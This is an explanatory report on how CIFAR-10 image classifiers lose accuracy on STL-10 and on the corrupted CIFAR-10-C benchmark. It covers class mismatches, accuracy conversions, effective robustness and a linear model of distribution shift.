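# How CIFAR-10 classifiers fare on STL-10 and on CIFAR-10-C, and why

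## What are CIFAR-10, STL-10 and CIFAR-10-C, and what kind of shift is each?

Image classification means assigning a picture to one category from a fixed list. A training procedure adjusts a classifier's internal numbers until its predictions match the labels that people have given to a large set of images. Researchers then measure the classifier's test accuracy, which is the share of images it labels correctly in a separate test set that played no part in training.

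Most such classifiers are neural networks, which process an image through a series of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. The last layer of the networks in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) is a softmax classifier, which converts the class scores into probabilities. An image's features are the intermediate numbers a network computes for it, usually those from the layer just before the final classifier.

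Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) explain in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* that a classifier's measured test accuracy will be close to its accuracy on the whole training distribution if the test images come from that distribution and there are enough of them. This does not guarantee similar accuracy on images from other distributions. In-distribution data come from the same source as the training set, which for a CIFAR-10 classifier means the CIFAR-10 test set. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from any other distribution, whether or not the classifier does worse on them. STL-10 and CIFAR-10-C are both OOD for a CIFAR-10 classifier, but for very different reasons.

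### How the datasets came about

Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton built CIFAR-10 as a cleanly labelled subset of Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. It has 60,000 images in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The training set has 50,000 images, and the test set has 10,000, with exactly 1,000 drawn at random from each class. The class boundaries are partly a matter of convention. *The CIFAR-10 dataset* counts sedans and SUVs as automobiles and only big trucks as trucks, and leaves pickups out of both.

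The Tiny Images team entered about 75,000 nouns from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, into several search engines. Many of the results did not show the thing searched for, so the CIFAR-10 team picked out the relevant keywords for each class, paid students to select pictures that fitted, checked the students' choices and removed near-duplicates. Recht and colleagues later traced every CIFAR-10 image back to its keyword and found that the most common keyword among the airplanes is "stealth_bomber", with "stealth_fighter" third. A network trained on these images therefore learns a version of "airplane" that leans towards two distinctive military aircraft. More pictures from the same pool would be the cleanest test of such a network, but Tiny Images has been retracted because images gathered from the web may contain sensitive information, according to the UC Irvine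 ML Repository's *CIFAR-10* entry.

Coates, Lee and Ng (2011) introduced STL-10 in *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning* to test methods that learn mostly from unlabelled pictures. It has 100,000 unlabelled images and only 1,300 labelled ones per class, 500 for training and 800 for testing, all of 96 by 96 pixels. Stanford's page for the dataset describes it as inspired by CIFAR-10, with modifications. One modification is that the pictures come from labelled examples in ImageNet, according to git-disl's *stl10 datset* page. Deng (2009) describes ImageNet as a collection of clean, full-resolution images, also organised by WordNet and assembled with the help of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Other researchers later used STL-10 to test classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. The STL-10 accuracy that Coates and colleagues report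 is for a system that learned from 100 STL-10 labels per class, so it doesn't show how well a CIFAR-10 classifier does on STL-10.

CIFAR-10-C contains no new photographs at all. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, wrote algorithms that imitate the ways in which pictures go wrong, applied them to ImageNet and released a CIFAR-10 edition alongside. The main set has fifteen corruptions:

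- noise: Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise (from the discrete nature of light) and impulse noise (scattered wrong pixels, as from bit errors)
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Hendrycks and Dietterich added one extra corruption to each group (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) so that researchers could tune their methods without using the main fifteen. Each of the nineteen corruptions comes at five levels of severity, from 1 (mild) to 5 (strong), so the full benchmark contains 95 altered copies of the 10,000 test images. An average "over CIFAR-10-C" may cover fifteen corruptions or nineteen, and the two averages are not interchangeable. Severity 3 of one corruption also need not match severity 3 of another, since fog, for example,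 often hides an object more than a change of brightness does.

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as the average, over corruptions c, of

P( f(c(x)) = y ),

where f is the classifier and the pair (x, y) is an image and its label from the original distribution. The formula shows what is special about this kind of test. The images and labels are the old ones, and only c is new, so each corrupted picture has a clean twin. If a classifier gets the twin right and the corrupted copy wrong, the corruption is to blame. STL-10 offers no twins. A comparison there is between averages over two different sets of photographs, and some of the difference may come from one set simply being harder. The attribution also depends on the network not having trained on the corruptions, a practice that Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage.

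### Frogs and monkeys

STL-10 and CIFAR-10 share nine classes, but STL-10 has monkeys in place of CIFAR-10's frogs. A CIFAR-10 classifier has no monkey label, so it gets every monkey wrong, which caps its accuracy on the full STL-10 at 90 percent however well it generalizes. A classifier that scores 77 percent on the shared classes would score about 69 percent with the monkeys included.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) therefore drops the monkey class from STL-10. Its classifiers never train on STL-10, so it can pool the labelled training and test images for a test set of 11,700 images, 1,300 in each of nine classes. *Contrastively Smoothed Class Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Dai, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) removes the unshared class from both datasets, so its network has only nine possible outputs in both training and testing. A network trained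 on all ten CIFAR-10 classes can still misclassify an STL-10 bird as a frog. This difference probably has little effect, but it is one reason why results from different papers do not match exactly.

CIFAR-10 and STL-10 also number their classes differently. CIFAR-10 starts with airplane, automobile, bird, while STL-10 starts with airplane, bird, car. Horse is also one place earlier in STL-10, which has no frog class before it. Matching labels by position would count correct predictions for birds, cars and horses as errors, so a perfect classifier would appear to score only 67 percent on the nine shared classes.

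### Covariate shift and semantic shift

Write X for the image and Y for its correct label. P(X) is then the distribution of images, and P(Y|X) is the probability of each label given the image. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, use these two quantities to sort the ways in which test data can depart from training data. In a covariate shift the inputs change in distribution while the correct label for a given input stays the same:

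P_train(X) ≠ P_test(X), but P_train(Y|X) = P_test(Y|X).

In a semantic shift the second equality fails:

P_train(Y|X) ≠ P_test(Y|X).

The second formula also covers relabelling the same pictures by a new rule. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) defines semantic shift by the usual, narrower case, in which the test data contain classes that were absent from training. For example, the probability of "monkey" is zero for every image under CIFAR-10's labelling, but close to one for a clear photograph of a monkey under STL-10's.

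The full STL-10 mixes semantic and covariate shift, and removing the monkeys leaves a covariate shift. The photographs are new, but a picture of a horse should still be labelled "horse". The class proportions also change slightly, from a tenth each to a ninth, but this doesn't change the correct label for any photograph. CIFAR-10-C is a covariate shift by construction, since each altered image keeps the label of its original, and Jaziri and colleagues use corrupted CIFAR-10 images as their example of one.

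Both verdicts rest on assumptions that may not fully hold. The one for STL-10 depends on "truck" meaning the same thing in both datasets, and Stanford's page has no counterpart to Krizhevsky's rule about pickups. The one for CIFAR-10-C depends on the picture still showing what the label names. A strong enough corruption could remove the evidence for the label, and then even an ideal observer would have to guess. These problems are minor for most images, but the one about strong corruptions matters when deciding how much of an accuracy loss to attribute to the network.

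If STL-10 and CIFAR-10-C are both covariate shifts, they have to be distinguished in another way, such as by how the test sets were made. Miller and colleagues separate three ways of making shifted test sets for CIFAR-10 classifiers: repeating the original collection process, borrowing another benchmark with compatible labels, and perturbing the existing test images. The first two yield new photographs of the same classes from another source or procedure. This report calls both "dataset shift", though the phrase often refers to any change in distribution. The third is a corruption shift, in which an algorithm alters the original test images.

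CIFAR-10-C is closer to CIFAR-10 in content than STL-10 is. A CIFAR-10 horse with fog added is the same horse in the same pose against the same background, while an STL-10 horse is a different animal in a different field. People sometimes contrast the two datasets by calling STL-10 "semantically similar" to CIFAR-10, but that is true of CIFAR-10-C as well. Anyone who expects CIFAR-10-C to lower accuracy more therefore needs a reason other than similarity of content.

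### What else differs between CIFAR-10 and STL-10

Several things change at once between CIFAR-10 and STL-10. The images come from a different source, so the mixture within each class differs. CIFAR-10's airplanes include stealth bombers, and nobody matched STL-10's airplanes to that mixture. Framing may differ too. *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10*, which describes labelling 400 of the images by hand, reports that birds appear at many magnifications, angles and poses, and sometimes only in part. CIFAR-10's annotators were also given their own instructions, such as to reject images with two objects of the same class. Other people selected STL-10's ImageNet photographs for another project, so there is no particular reason to expect the object to fill the same share of the frame.

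STL-10 images also have a higher resolution, 96 by 96 pixels compared with 32 by 32 for CIFAR-10, so researchers usually shrink them to 32 by 32 before testing. Coates and colleagues mention "downsampled versions" and Dai and colleagues say they resize the images, but neither group specifies the method. The method matters, at least in principle. Each 3 by 3 block of pixels becomes one pixel. Averaging the nine values smooths fine texture and cuts independent pixel noise to a third of its size, while keeping one value and discarding the other eight preserves the noise and leaves jagged edges. Other filters fall somewhere in between.

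Resizing the STL-10 images is a confound. Like the blur and pixelation in CIFAR-10-C, resizing is an algorithm applied to the image, and it can produce mild versions of the same effects. Part of any accuracy drop on STL-10 may therefore come from corruption shift rather than from the photographs being new.

Two other test sets help separate the shifts that STL-10 combines. Recht and colleagues made CIFAR-10.1 by going back to Tiny Images and repeating the original procedure, keyword by keyword, so the source, resolution and class mixture stay almost fixed. CINIC-10 takes pictures from ImageNet, as STL-10 does, but has all ten CIFAR-10 classes.

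| Test set | Source of the pictures | Classes used | Images | Main change from the CIFAR-10 test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | Tiny Images | 10 | about 2,000 | new pictures, same source and keywords |
| CINIC-10 (ImageNet part) | ImageNet | 10 | 70,000 | new source |
| STL-10 | ImageNet | 9 | 11,700 | new source, shrunk from 96 by 96 pixels |
| CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10 test set | 10 | 10,000 per corruption and severity | altered by an algorithm |

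### The claim under examination

A common claim about these benchmarks runs as follows: a change of dataset that keeps the classes need not cause generalization failure, whereas a corruption does. The first half runs against a good deal of textbook wording. Tamang and colleagues write that a model will perform poorly on OOD data if it has learned in the standard way, by minimising its average error on the training examples. Their reason is that training error no longer reflects error on the new distribution. That establishes the loss of a guarantee, which is a weaker thing than a loss of accuracy. The theoretical bounds that Miller and colleagues review have the form

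|accuracy on D − accuracy on D′| ≤ d(D, D′),

where D and D′ are the two distributions and d is a distance between them. A large distance permits a large drop without requiring one. Theory leaves the matter open, and measurements have to settle it.

The claim can mean two things. One is that the drop in accuracy from the CIFAR-10 test set to STL-10 is tolerable, while the drop to CIFAR-10-C is not. This reading needs a stated standard for how large a drop is tolerable, and it is far from obviously true, given that the unadapted network of Dai and colleagues reached only 77.0 percent on STL-10.

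The other reading is about the features inside the network. On this reading, STL-10 images produce features much like those of CIFAR-10 images, so the final layer still receives the kind of input it was fitted to, while corrupted images produce unfamiliar features. This could be true even if the accuracy reading is false, and vice versa. Suppose the final layer computes its class scores as Wh + b, where h is the vector of features and W and b are fixed after training. If a shift moves the features by δ, the scores move by Wδ. If Wδ is zero or raises every class score equally, the prediction stays the same, however large δ is. Conversely, the features of a whole test set can keep the same average and spread while some cat images get features typical of dog images.

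The second half of the claim is stronger than the first. "Need not" is true if some classifiers don't fail when the dataset changes. "Does", taken literally, would have to hold for every corruption, but Hendrycks and Dietterich observe that a corruption such as Gaussian noise can be benign or destructive depending on its severity. The second half is easier to defend as a claim about particular corruptions at particular strengths.

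## How much accuracy does a CIFAR-10 classifier lose on STL-10 and on CIFAR-10-C?

On the full STL-10 test set, well-trained CIFAR-10 classifiers lose about 20 percentage points of accuracy. STL-10's monkey class, which CIFAR-10 lacks, may account for about 8 of those points, which would leave a loss of 11 to 13 on the classes the two datasets share. There is no comparable single figure for CIFAR-10-C, because the loss depends on the corruption, its severity and how the network was trained. One unusual network lost more than 30 points under a severe corruption. The results below do not establish whether an ordinary classifier loses more accuracy on the average corruption than on STL-10.

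### The same networks on both test sets

In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) tested the same small networks on both STL-10 and CIFAR-10-C, so differences between the two results don't come from using different networks. They used the nine STL-10 classes shared with CIFAR-10, which have 7,200 test images, and 18 CIFAR-10-C corruptions at severity 4.

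They compared three ways of learning from the CIFAR-10 training images. Ordinary training produces a single set of weights, the adjustable numbers in a network. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained networks, here ten. A Bayesian neural network averages predictions over many sets of weights, sampled according to how plausible each set is given the training images and prior assumptions.

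On clean CIFAR-10 images, the Bayesian network beat both the ordinary network and the ensemble. On STL-10 it still beat the ordinary network, but the ensemble did clearly better. Under all four kinds of noise (Gaussian, shot, impulse and speckle), the Bayesian network did worse than even the ordinary network.

Izmailov and colleagues also report results for a larger network, ResNet-20, on the strongest level of pixelation. The ordinary version classifies 69 percent of the images correctly and the Bayesian version 44 percent, although the Bayesian version is more than 5 points better on clean images. Pixelation therefore lowers the Bayesian version's accuracy by over 30 points more than the ordinary version's. Both versions were tested on the same images, so this difference must come from the networks and not from information lost to pixelation.

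These results partly support the claim, since a corruption did damage that a change of dataset did not. But they mainly concern how the methods rank, and that ranking can also change with the dataset. When the same team trained convolutional networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and tested them on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), the Bayesian networks fell nearly 20 points behind ordinary training. The small CIFAR-10 networks were also trained without data augmentation, the common practice of adding altered copies of the training images, so their accuracies may not be typical.

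### Accuracy on STL-10, with and without monkeys

Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, trained three larger networks only on CIFAR-10 and tested them on STL-10. With ordinary training, the accuracy of VGG-16, a plain stack of 16 layers, fell from 93.17 percent on CIFAR-10 to 72.42 percent on STL-10. PreResNet-164, which has 164 layers and shortcuts that carry information past some of them, fell from 95.49 to 75.56 percent. WideResNet-28x10, which has 28 layers, most of them ten times the usual width, fell from 96.41 to 76.75 percent.

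These figures include the monkey images, so they can't be compared with the 77.0 percent that Dai and colleagues report for an unadapted network on nine classes.

A result from Millard, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Humble your Overconfident Networks*, shows how to convert between the two. Their ordinary VGG16 scores 71.83 percent on STL-10. Suppose that they kept the monkeys:

- The test set has 800 images in each of ten classes, or 8,000 in all.
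- 71.83 percent of 8,000 is about 5,746 correct answers.
- If every monkey counts as an error, all 5,746 come from the 7,200 images in the shared classes.
- Accuracy on the shared classes is then 5,746 / 7,200, or 79.8 percent.

The shortcut is to divide the reported accuracy by 0.9. The same paper reports 71.13 percent for a version of the network that went through a further sampling procedure, and dividing by 0.9 gives 79.0 percent.

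Millard and colleagues mention the mismatch between frogs and monkeys but do not say that they removed the monkeys. They probably kept them, because their score is within 0.6 points of the one Maddox and colleagues obtained for the same design with monkeys included. If they had removed the monkeys, their network would be almost 9 points worse on the shared classes than Maddox and colleagues' network. That would be surprising, because the two teams' VGG networks are only 1.6 points apart on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes.

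Dividing by 0.9 can also overstate the accuracy. The simplest way to renumber STL-10's labels to match CIFAR-10's pairs the two leftover classes, so that "frog" becomes the right answer for a monkey. Maddox and colleagues do not say how they scored the monkeys. They must have renumbered the labels in some way, since otherwise only six classes would match and accuracy could barely pass 70 percent, even if the network called every monkey a horse (the CIFAR-10 class in the monkey's position). If A is the accuracy on all ten classes and m is the share of monkeys that count as correct, then

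accuracy on the shared classes = (A − 0.1m) / 0.9.

If none of the monkey images counted as correct (m = 0), WideResNet-28x10 gets 85.3 percent on the shared classes. If 30 percent of them did, it gets 81.9 percent. The converted figures assume m = 0, so they are upper limits on accuracy, and the losses calculated from them are lower limits.

The clean accuracies have a similar but smaller problem, because they include frog images. Even if a network classified every frog correctly, removing those images would lower its clean accuracy by only 0.4 to 0.8 points.

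Training method makes little difference to accuracy on STL-10. Maddox and colleagues (2019) tried several alternatives to ordinary training, and for each network the best and worst scores are less than a point apart. The three network designs differ from one another by more than 4 points. *Collapsed Inference for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2023) used one of the same methods and reports 72.30 percent for VGG-16 and 76.30 percent for PreResNet-164, within half a point of Maddox and colleagues' results. An ensemble helps somewhat more. Millard and colleagues reach 73.74 percent by combining five VGG16 networks, a gain of about 2 points.

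The losses are also too large to be sampling error. With 8,000 test images and an accuracy near 75 percent, the 95 percent margin of error is about 1 percentage point.

### New photographs from the original source

Some of the loss on STL-10 would probably occur with any new set of photographs. CIFAR-10.1, a test set made by repeating the original collection process, gives a rough idea of how much. Recht and colleagues found that the accuracy of VGG and ResNet networks fell from 93 percent on the original test set to about 85 percent on CIFAR-10.1. Because CIFAR-10.1 has only about 2,000 images, the margin of error on the 85 percent figure is around 1.6 points.

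These networks therefore lose about 8 points, while VGG-16 loses at least 12.7 on the classes that STL-10 shares with CIFAR-10. Changing the source of the images could add as little as 5 points to the loss, though it would add more if some monkeys were counted as correct. This is a rough estimate, because the networks are not identical and the losses from two changes need not add up. It also includes any loss from shrinking STL-10's larger photographs.

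CINIC-10 avoids the monkey problem because it has no monkey class. But its ImageNet pictures are also shrunk from larger ones, as *CINIC-10 is not ImageNet or CIFAR-10* (2018) explains.

### What a CIFAR-10-C score averages

A score on CIFAR-10-C can summarise very different sets of tests. Write A(c, s) for a network's accuracy on corruption c at severity s. The overall average for K corruptions is

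(1 / 5K) × the sum of A(c, s) over all K corruptions and all five severities.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) averages over both corruptions and severities. *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (2021) does the same with the main fifteen corruptions. *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (2026) instead averages over all nineteen corruptions separately at each severity and treats the clean test set as severity 0. The resulting six accuracies show how performance changes as the corruptions get stronger.

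The choice of severity can determine whether a corruption looks more harmful than STL-10. Suppose a network loses 12 points of accuracy on STL-10, and 1, 3, 6, 14 and 31 points on a corruption at severities 1 to 5. Its average loss on the corruption is 11 points, slightly less than on STL-10, but its loss at severity 5 is more than twice its STL-10 loss. Corruptions will therefore look worse in a paper that reports only the highest severity than in one that averages over all five.

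Preprocessing also matters. Networks usually receive images whose pixel values have been rescaled using the training set's average and spread. *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* stresses that the corrupted images need the same rescaling, since any mismatch would introduce another shift. For example, recalculating the average from a set of brightened images would cancel part of the brightening.

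The accuracy from which the loss is measured also varies. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures. One subtracts accuracy on corrupted images from accuracy on the clean test set, which is the accuracy drop as defined here. The other subtracts it from accuracy on the training images. A network with 100 percent accuracy on its training images, 95 percent on the clean test set and 80 percent on corrupted images loses 15 points by the first measure and 20 by the second.

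Nakai and colleagues point out that choosing the network with the smallest accuracy gap can favour one with low accuracy everywhere. In the extreme case, a classifier that guesses at random among ten classes scores about 10 percent on any balanced test set, so it loses no accuracy under corruption.

### Does STL-10 cost less than a corruption?

The table gives accuracies in percent and drops in percentage points. A dash means there is no figure to compare. The last column excludes the monkey images by assuming that all of them were counted as errors, so its estimates are low.

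| Test | Study | Network | Clean accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Drop | Drop on shared classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10, ten classes | Maddox and colleagues, 2019 | VGG-16 | 93.17 | 72.42 | 20.75 | 12.7 |
| STL-10, ten classes | Maddox and colleagues, 2019 | PreResNet-164 | 95.49 | 75.56 | 19.93 | 11.5 |
| STL-10, ten classes | Maddox and colleagues, 2019 | WideResNet-28x10 | 96.41 | 76.75 | 19.66 | 11.1 |
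| STL-10, probably ten classes | Millard and colleagues, 2025 | VGG16 | – | 71.83 | – | – |
| STL-10, nine classes | Dai and colleagues, 2019 | unadapted network | – | 77.0 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10.1 | Recht and colleagues, 2018 | VGG and ResNet | 93 | about 85 | about 8 | – |
| CIFAR-10-C, pixelation, severity 5 | Izmailov and colleagues, 2021 | ResNet-20, ordinary | – | 69 | under 26 | – |
| CIFAR-10-C, pixelation, severity 5 | Izmailov and colleagues, 2021 | ResNet-20, Bayesian | – | 44 | over 30 | – |

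The limits in the last two rows follow from the Bayesian network's 5-point lead on clean images. Its accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent, so the ordinary network must score below 95 percent on clean images and lose less than 26 points on pixelated ones. The ordinary network presumably does at least as well on clean images as on pixelated ones, so its clean accuracy is at least 69 percent. The Bayesian network's clean accuracy is then above 74 percent, and it loses more than 30 points.

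The Bayesian ResNet-20 therefore loses more to strong pixelation than any network in the table loses on STL-10, even with the monkey images included. The ordinary ResNet-20 scores 69 percent, lower than every STL-10 score in the table, but a weak network could score that low after only a small drop. Its loss could be anywhere up to 26 points, so it may be smaller or larger than the 11 to 13 points that the better networks lose on the shared classes.

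A weak enough corruption must lower accuracy less than STL-10 does, because the drop in accuracy approaches zero as the altered picture approaches the original. For WideResNet-28x10, any corruption that leaves accuracy above about 85 percent lowers it less than STL-10 does. That threshold is a few points lower if some monkeys counted as correct.

How severe a corruption is depends on the classifier, even for brightness and fog, which might seem mild. In the digit experiments of Izmailov and colleagues, a deep ensemble kept more than 90 percent accuracy under both, while one type of Bayesian network did no better than random guessing. Digits are much simpler than CIFAR-10 photographs, so the 90 percent figure does not carry over to CIFAR-10.

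None of these results includes an ordinary network's average over all of CIFAR-10-C, so we can't use them to compare averages. RobustBench is a useful place to look for one, since Croce and colleagues publish a breakdown by corruption and severity and also test their models on CIFAR-10.1 and CINIC-10. But most of those models come from robustness research, so their average would reveal little about an ordinary classifier.

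### The case for calling a change of dataset mild

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Data for Training Cannot Ensure Out-of-distribution Generalization*, give a different reason to regard a change of dataset as mild. They trained a small WideResNet on either the CIFAR-10 pictures or the ImageNet pictures in CINIC-10, then tested it on the other set. Its error there was higher than on pictures from the same source as its training data, but it kept falling as the training set grew.

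Zhang and colleagues trained a network only to tell birds from cats, using clear images and images with a blur level of 3. With more data, its error fell steadily on lightly blurred test images but not on extremely blurred ones, where adding data sometimes increased the error. They found the same pattern for small and large rotations. They conclude that models can perform well on another dataset and that the degree of the shift matters more than its type.

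This is good evidence that CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures have a lot in common. If training on more CIFAR-10 images keeps reducing errors on ImageNet images, the network must be learning something that applies to both. It is weaker evidence that the loss of accuracy is small. Zhang and colleagues describe the decline in error as a power law, which has the form

error = C × n^(−b),

where n is the number of training images and C and b are constants. A change of dataset could double C and leave b unchanged. The error would then fall at the same proportional rate as before, but it would be twice as high at every size of training set.

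The comparison with blur is also uneven, because one experiment has ten classes and the other has two, and the blur goes up to level 20. If the levels are widths in pixels, a blur of 20 would leave very little of a picture 32 pixels across. The result shows that a change of dataset is milder than an extreme corruption, but many ordinary corruptions could be milder than the change of dataset.

The drop in accuracy on STL-10 can look small or large, depending on the measure. Random guessing among ten classes gets 10 percent accuracy. WideResNet-28x10 scores about 86 points above that on clean CIFAR-10 images and up to 75 points above it on the classes that STL-10 shares with CIFAR-10, so it keeps as much as 87 percent of its margin over chance. But its error rate roughly quadruples, from 3.6 percent to at least 14.7 percent.

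## Is the loss on STL-10 a failure of the model or the expected cost of new images?

Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers lose about as much accuracy on STL-10 as their CIFAR-10 accuracy predicts, so a network that drops 11 to 13 points has not done unusually badly. As a group, though, ordinary classifiers probably do perform badly, because most of the loss seems to come from what they learned from CIFAR-10 and only a little from STL-10's photographs being harder. Some corruptions, such as fog, lower accuracy almost as predictably as STL-10 does, but two networks with the same clean accuracy can perform very differently under Gaussian noise.

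### Three standards for failure

The simplest standard is the raw accuracy drop. A classifier fails if it loses more than a fixed number of points, but there is no basis in the benchmarks for choosing that number. With a limit of 10 points, a typical ResNet passes on CIFAR-10.1 and the networks in the previous section fail on STL-10's shared classes, but they all pass if the limit is 15. The raw drop also doesn't account for how hard the new images are.

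Effective robustness, a term that Miller and colleagues take from earlier work on ImageNet, compares a classifier with other classifiers. Suppose that ordinarily trained models with accuracy a on CIFAR-10 usually score p(a) on the shifted test set. Then, for a classifier f,

effective robustness of f = accuracy of f on the shifted set − p(accuracy of f on CIFAR-10).

A clearly negative value means that f does worse than its CIFAR-10 accuracy predicts. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) applies a similar correction to language models, removing the effect of in-domain performance before comparing results on different OOD test sets.

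The remaining standard compares the classifier with a reference that does not depend on CIFAR-10, such as a model trained on the target data or a group of people. If the reference does no better on the same images, the loss comes from the difficulty of the images rather than a failure of the classifier.

These standards can give different results. Suppose a network scores 95 percent on CIFAR-10 and 84 percent on new photographs, other networks that score 95 percent on CIFAR-10 also score 84 on the new photographs, and people score 94 on both sets. The network's raw drop is 11 points, its effective robustness is zero, and it scores 10 points below people on the new photographs.

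### How well CIFAR-10 accuracy predicts STL-10 accuracy

Miller and colleagues trained 1,895 models on CIFAR-10 and plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on the original test set, to see how closely one follows the other. Most of the models are convolutional networks, from VGG and ResNet to designs found by automated search. The rest are much older methods that work directly on pixels, such as nearest neighbours, random forests and logistic regression. For the comparison with STL-10, they removed the frogs from CIFAR-10 and stopped each model from answering "frog", so both accuracies cover the nine shared classes.

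The accuracies were plotted on a probit scale, which replaces an accuracy a with the number z that satisfies Φ(z) = a, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. An accuracy of 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1, and 97.7 percent becomes about 2. The scale stretches the range near 100 percent, so the step from 90 to 95 percent is 0.36, compared with 0.13 from 50 to 55 percent.

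The models fall close to a straight line on these axes for many of the shifts. The table gives R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for. A different team collected CIFAR-10.2, a second reproduction of CIFAR-10, from Tiny Images.

| Shifted test set | Models | R² | Typical distance from the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1,060 | 0.995 | 7 percent |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 1,060 | 0.997 | 5 percent |
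| CINIC-10 (ImageNet part) | 949 | 0.991 | 9 percent |
| STL-10 (nine classes) | 456 | 0.995 | 7 percent |
| CIFAR-10-C, fog | 790 | 0.990 | 10 percent |
| CIFAR-10-C, brightness | 519 | 0.940 | 24 percent |

The last column is the square root of 1 − R², which expresses the distance from the line as a share of the spread among models. Fog is nearly as regular as STL-10, and brightness is less regular. Snow, frost, defocus blur, elastic stretching, spatter and saturation also fit a line closely, with R² of about 0.94 or more. The loss can therefore be predictable when images are corrupted as well as when the dataset changes.

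R² rises with the range of models in the plot, so a few very weak models can produce a high value even if the good ones are poorly ordered. *ODP-Bench* (2025) illustrates this with several outliers below 40 percent accuracy. In a testbed that runs from logistic regression to modern networks, an R² of 0.995 does not guarantee that a network with 95.5 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 will do better on STL-10 than one with 95.3 percent.

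R² also doesn't measure how much accuracy the models lose, which depends on the line's height and slope. Miller and colleagues draw the STL-10 line without giving either number, but two networks tested by Maddox and colleagues allow a rough estimate. On the shared classes, and assuming that every monkey counted as an error, VGG-16 drops from 1.49 on CIFAR-10 to 0.86 on STL-10 on the probit scale, and WideResNet-28x10 drops from 1.80 to 1.05. The line through those two points has a slope of about 0.6 and puts a network with 95 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 83 percent on STL-10. The slope is less reliable than the height because the points are close together. If the line also passes near random guessing, which gets 11 percent on both nine-class sets, its slope is closer to 0.75.

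Training choices seem to affect accuracy on new images mostly through their effect on CIFAR-10 accuracy. Miller and colleagues varied the settings of a ridge regression, a random-feature model and a ResNet, trained them on 1,000 to 40,000 images, and tested the ResNet after each of 350 passes through the data. These changes moved the models along the line but not off it. The team ran this experiment on CIFAR-10.2, CINIC-10 and fog, and R² was above 0.99 for all three.

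An ordinary CIFAR-10 network therefore does not fail on STL-10 when judged by effective robustness. But this is partly because the baseline is a line fitted to ordinary models, so their average effective robustness has to be close to zero, even if they all lose 40 points. Individual models could still stray from that average, but Miller and colleagues found that few do. We can use effective robustness to identify a model that does worse than its peers, but not to judge whether the peers are any good.

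### Why the models might fall on a line

Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical setting in which a line appears. It has only two classes and much simpler data than photographs.

1. Each example has a label y, equally likely to be +1 or −1. Its d measurements, x, follow a normal distribution centred on yμ, with standard deviation σ in every direction.
2. A linear classifier multiplies the measurements by weights θ, adds them up and predicts the sign of θ·x. Its accuracy is Φ(z), where z = θ·μ / (‖θ‖σ).
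3. The shift multiplies μ by α, adds a push βΔ in a random direction Δ, and multiplies σ by γ.
4. Accuracy on the shifted data is then Φ(z′), where z′ = (α/γ)z + (β/γσ)(θ·Δ/‖θ‖).
5. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction chosen without knowledge of it. The last term is therefore close to zero, which leaves z′ ≈ (α/γ)z.

Their Theorem 1 says how close. With probability at least 1 − δ,

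|z′ − (α/γ)z| ≤ (β/γσ) √(2 ln(2/δ) / d).

The slope α/γ is the same for every classifier. It measures how much the shift weakens the difference between the classes relative to the variation within each class.

With a slope of 0.7, the value in their simulation, a classifier with 95 percent accuracy on the original data has z = 1.645, so z′ is about 1.15 and its shifted accuracy is about 87.5 percent. One with 85 percent accuracy has z = 1.036, so z′ is about 0.725 and its shifted accuracy is about 76.6 percent. The better classifier loses 7.5 points and the weaker one 8.4. But the better classifier's error rate rises by a factor of 2.5, from 5 to 12.5 percent, while the weaker one's rises by a factor of about 1.6. Which classifier is more robust therefore depends on whether one compares differences in accuracy or ratios of error rates, even though both are exactly on the line.

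The simulation uses d = 100,000, β = 0.5, γ = 1 and σ of about 0.032. With δ = 0.05, the theorem puts z′ within 0.14 of the line, so the classifier with 95 percent accuracy on the original distribution should score between about 84.5 and 90 percent on the shifted one. Nearest neighbours and random forests follow the same line in the simulation, although the theorem covers only linear classifiers.

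A loss that falls on the line can still be avoidable. In this setting, the push βΔ also helps to separate the shifted classes, but a classifier trained only on the original data can't learn its direction. If μ has length 1, the shifted centres are about √(0.7² + 0.5²) = 0.86 from the midpoint between them, but only 0.70 from it along the old direction. A classifier trained on enough shifted data could use the full 0.86.

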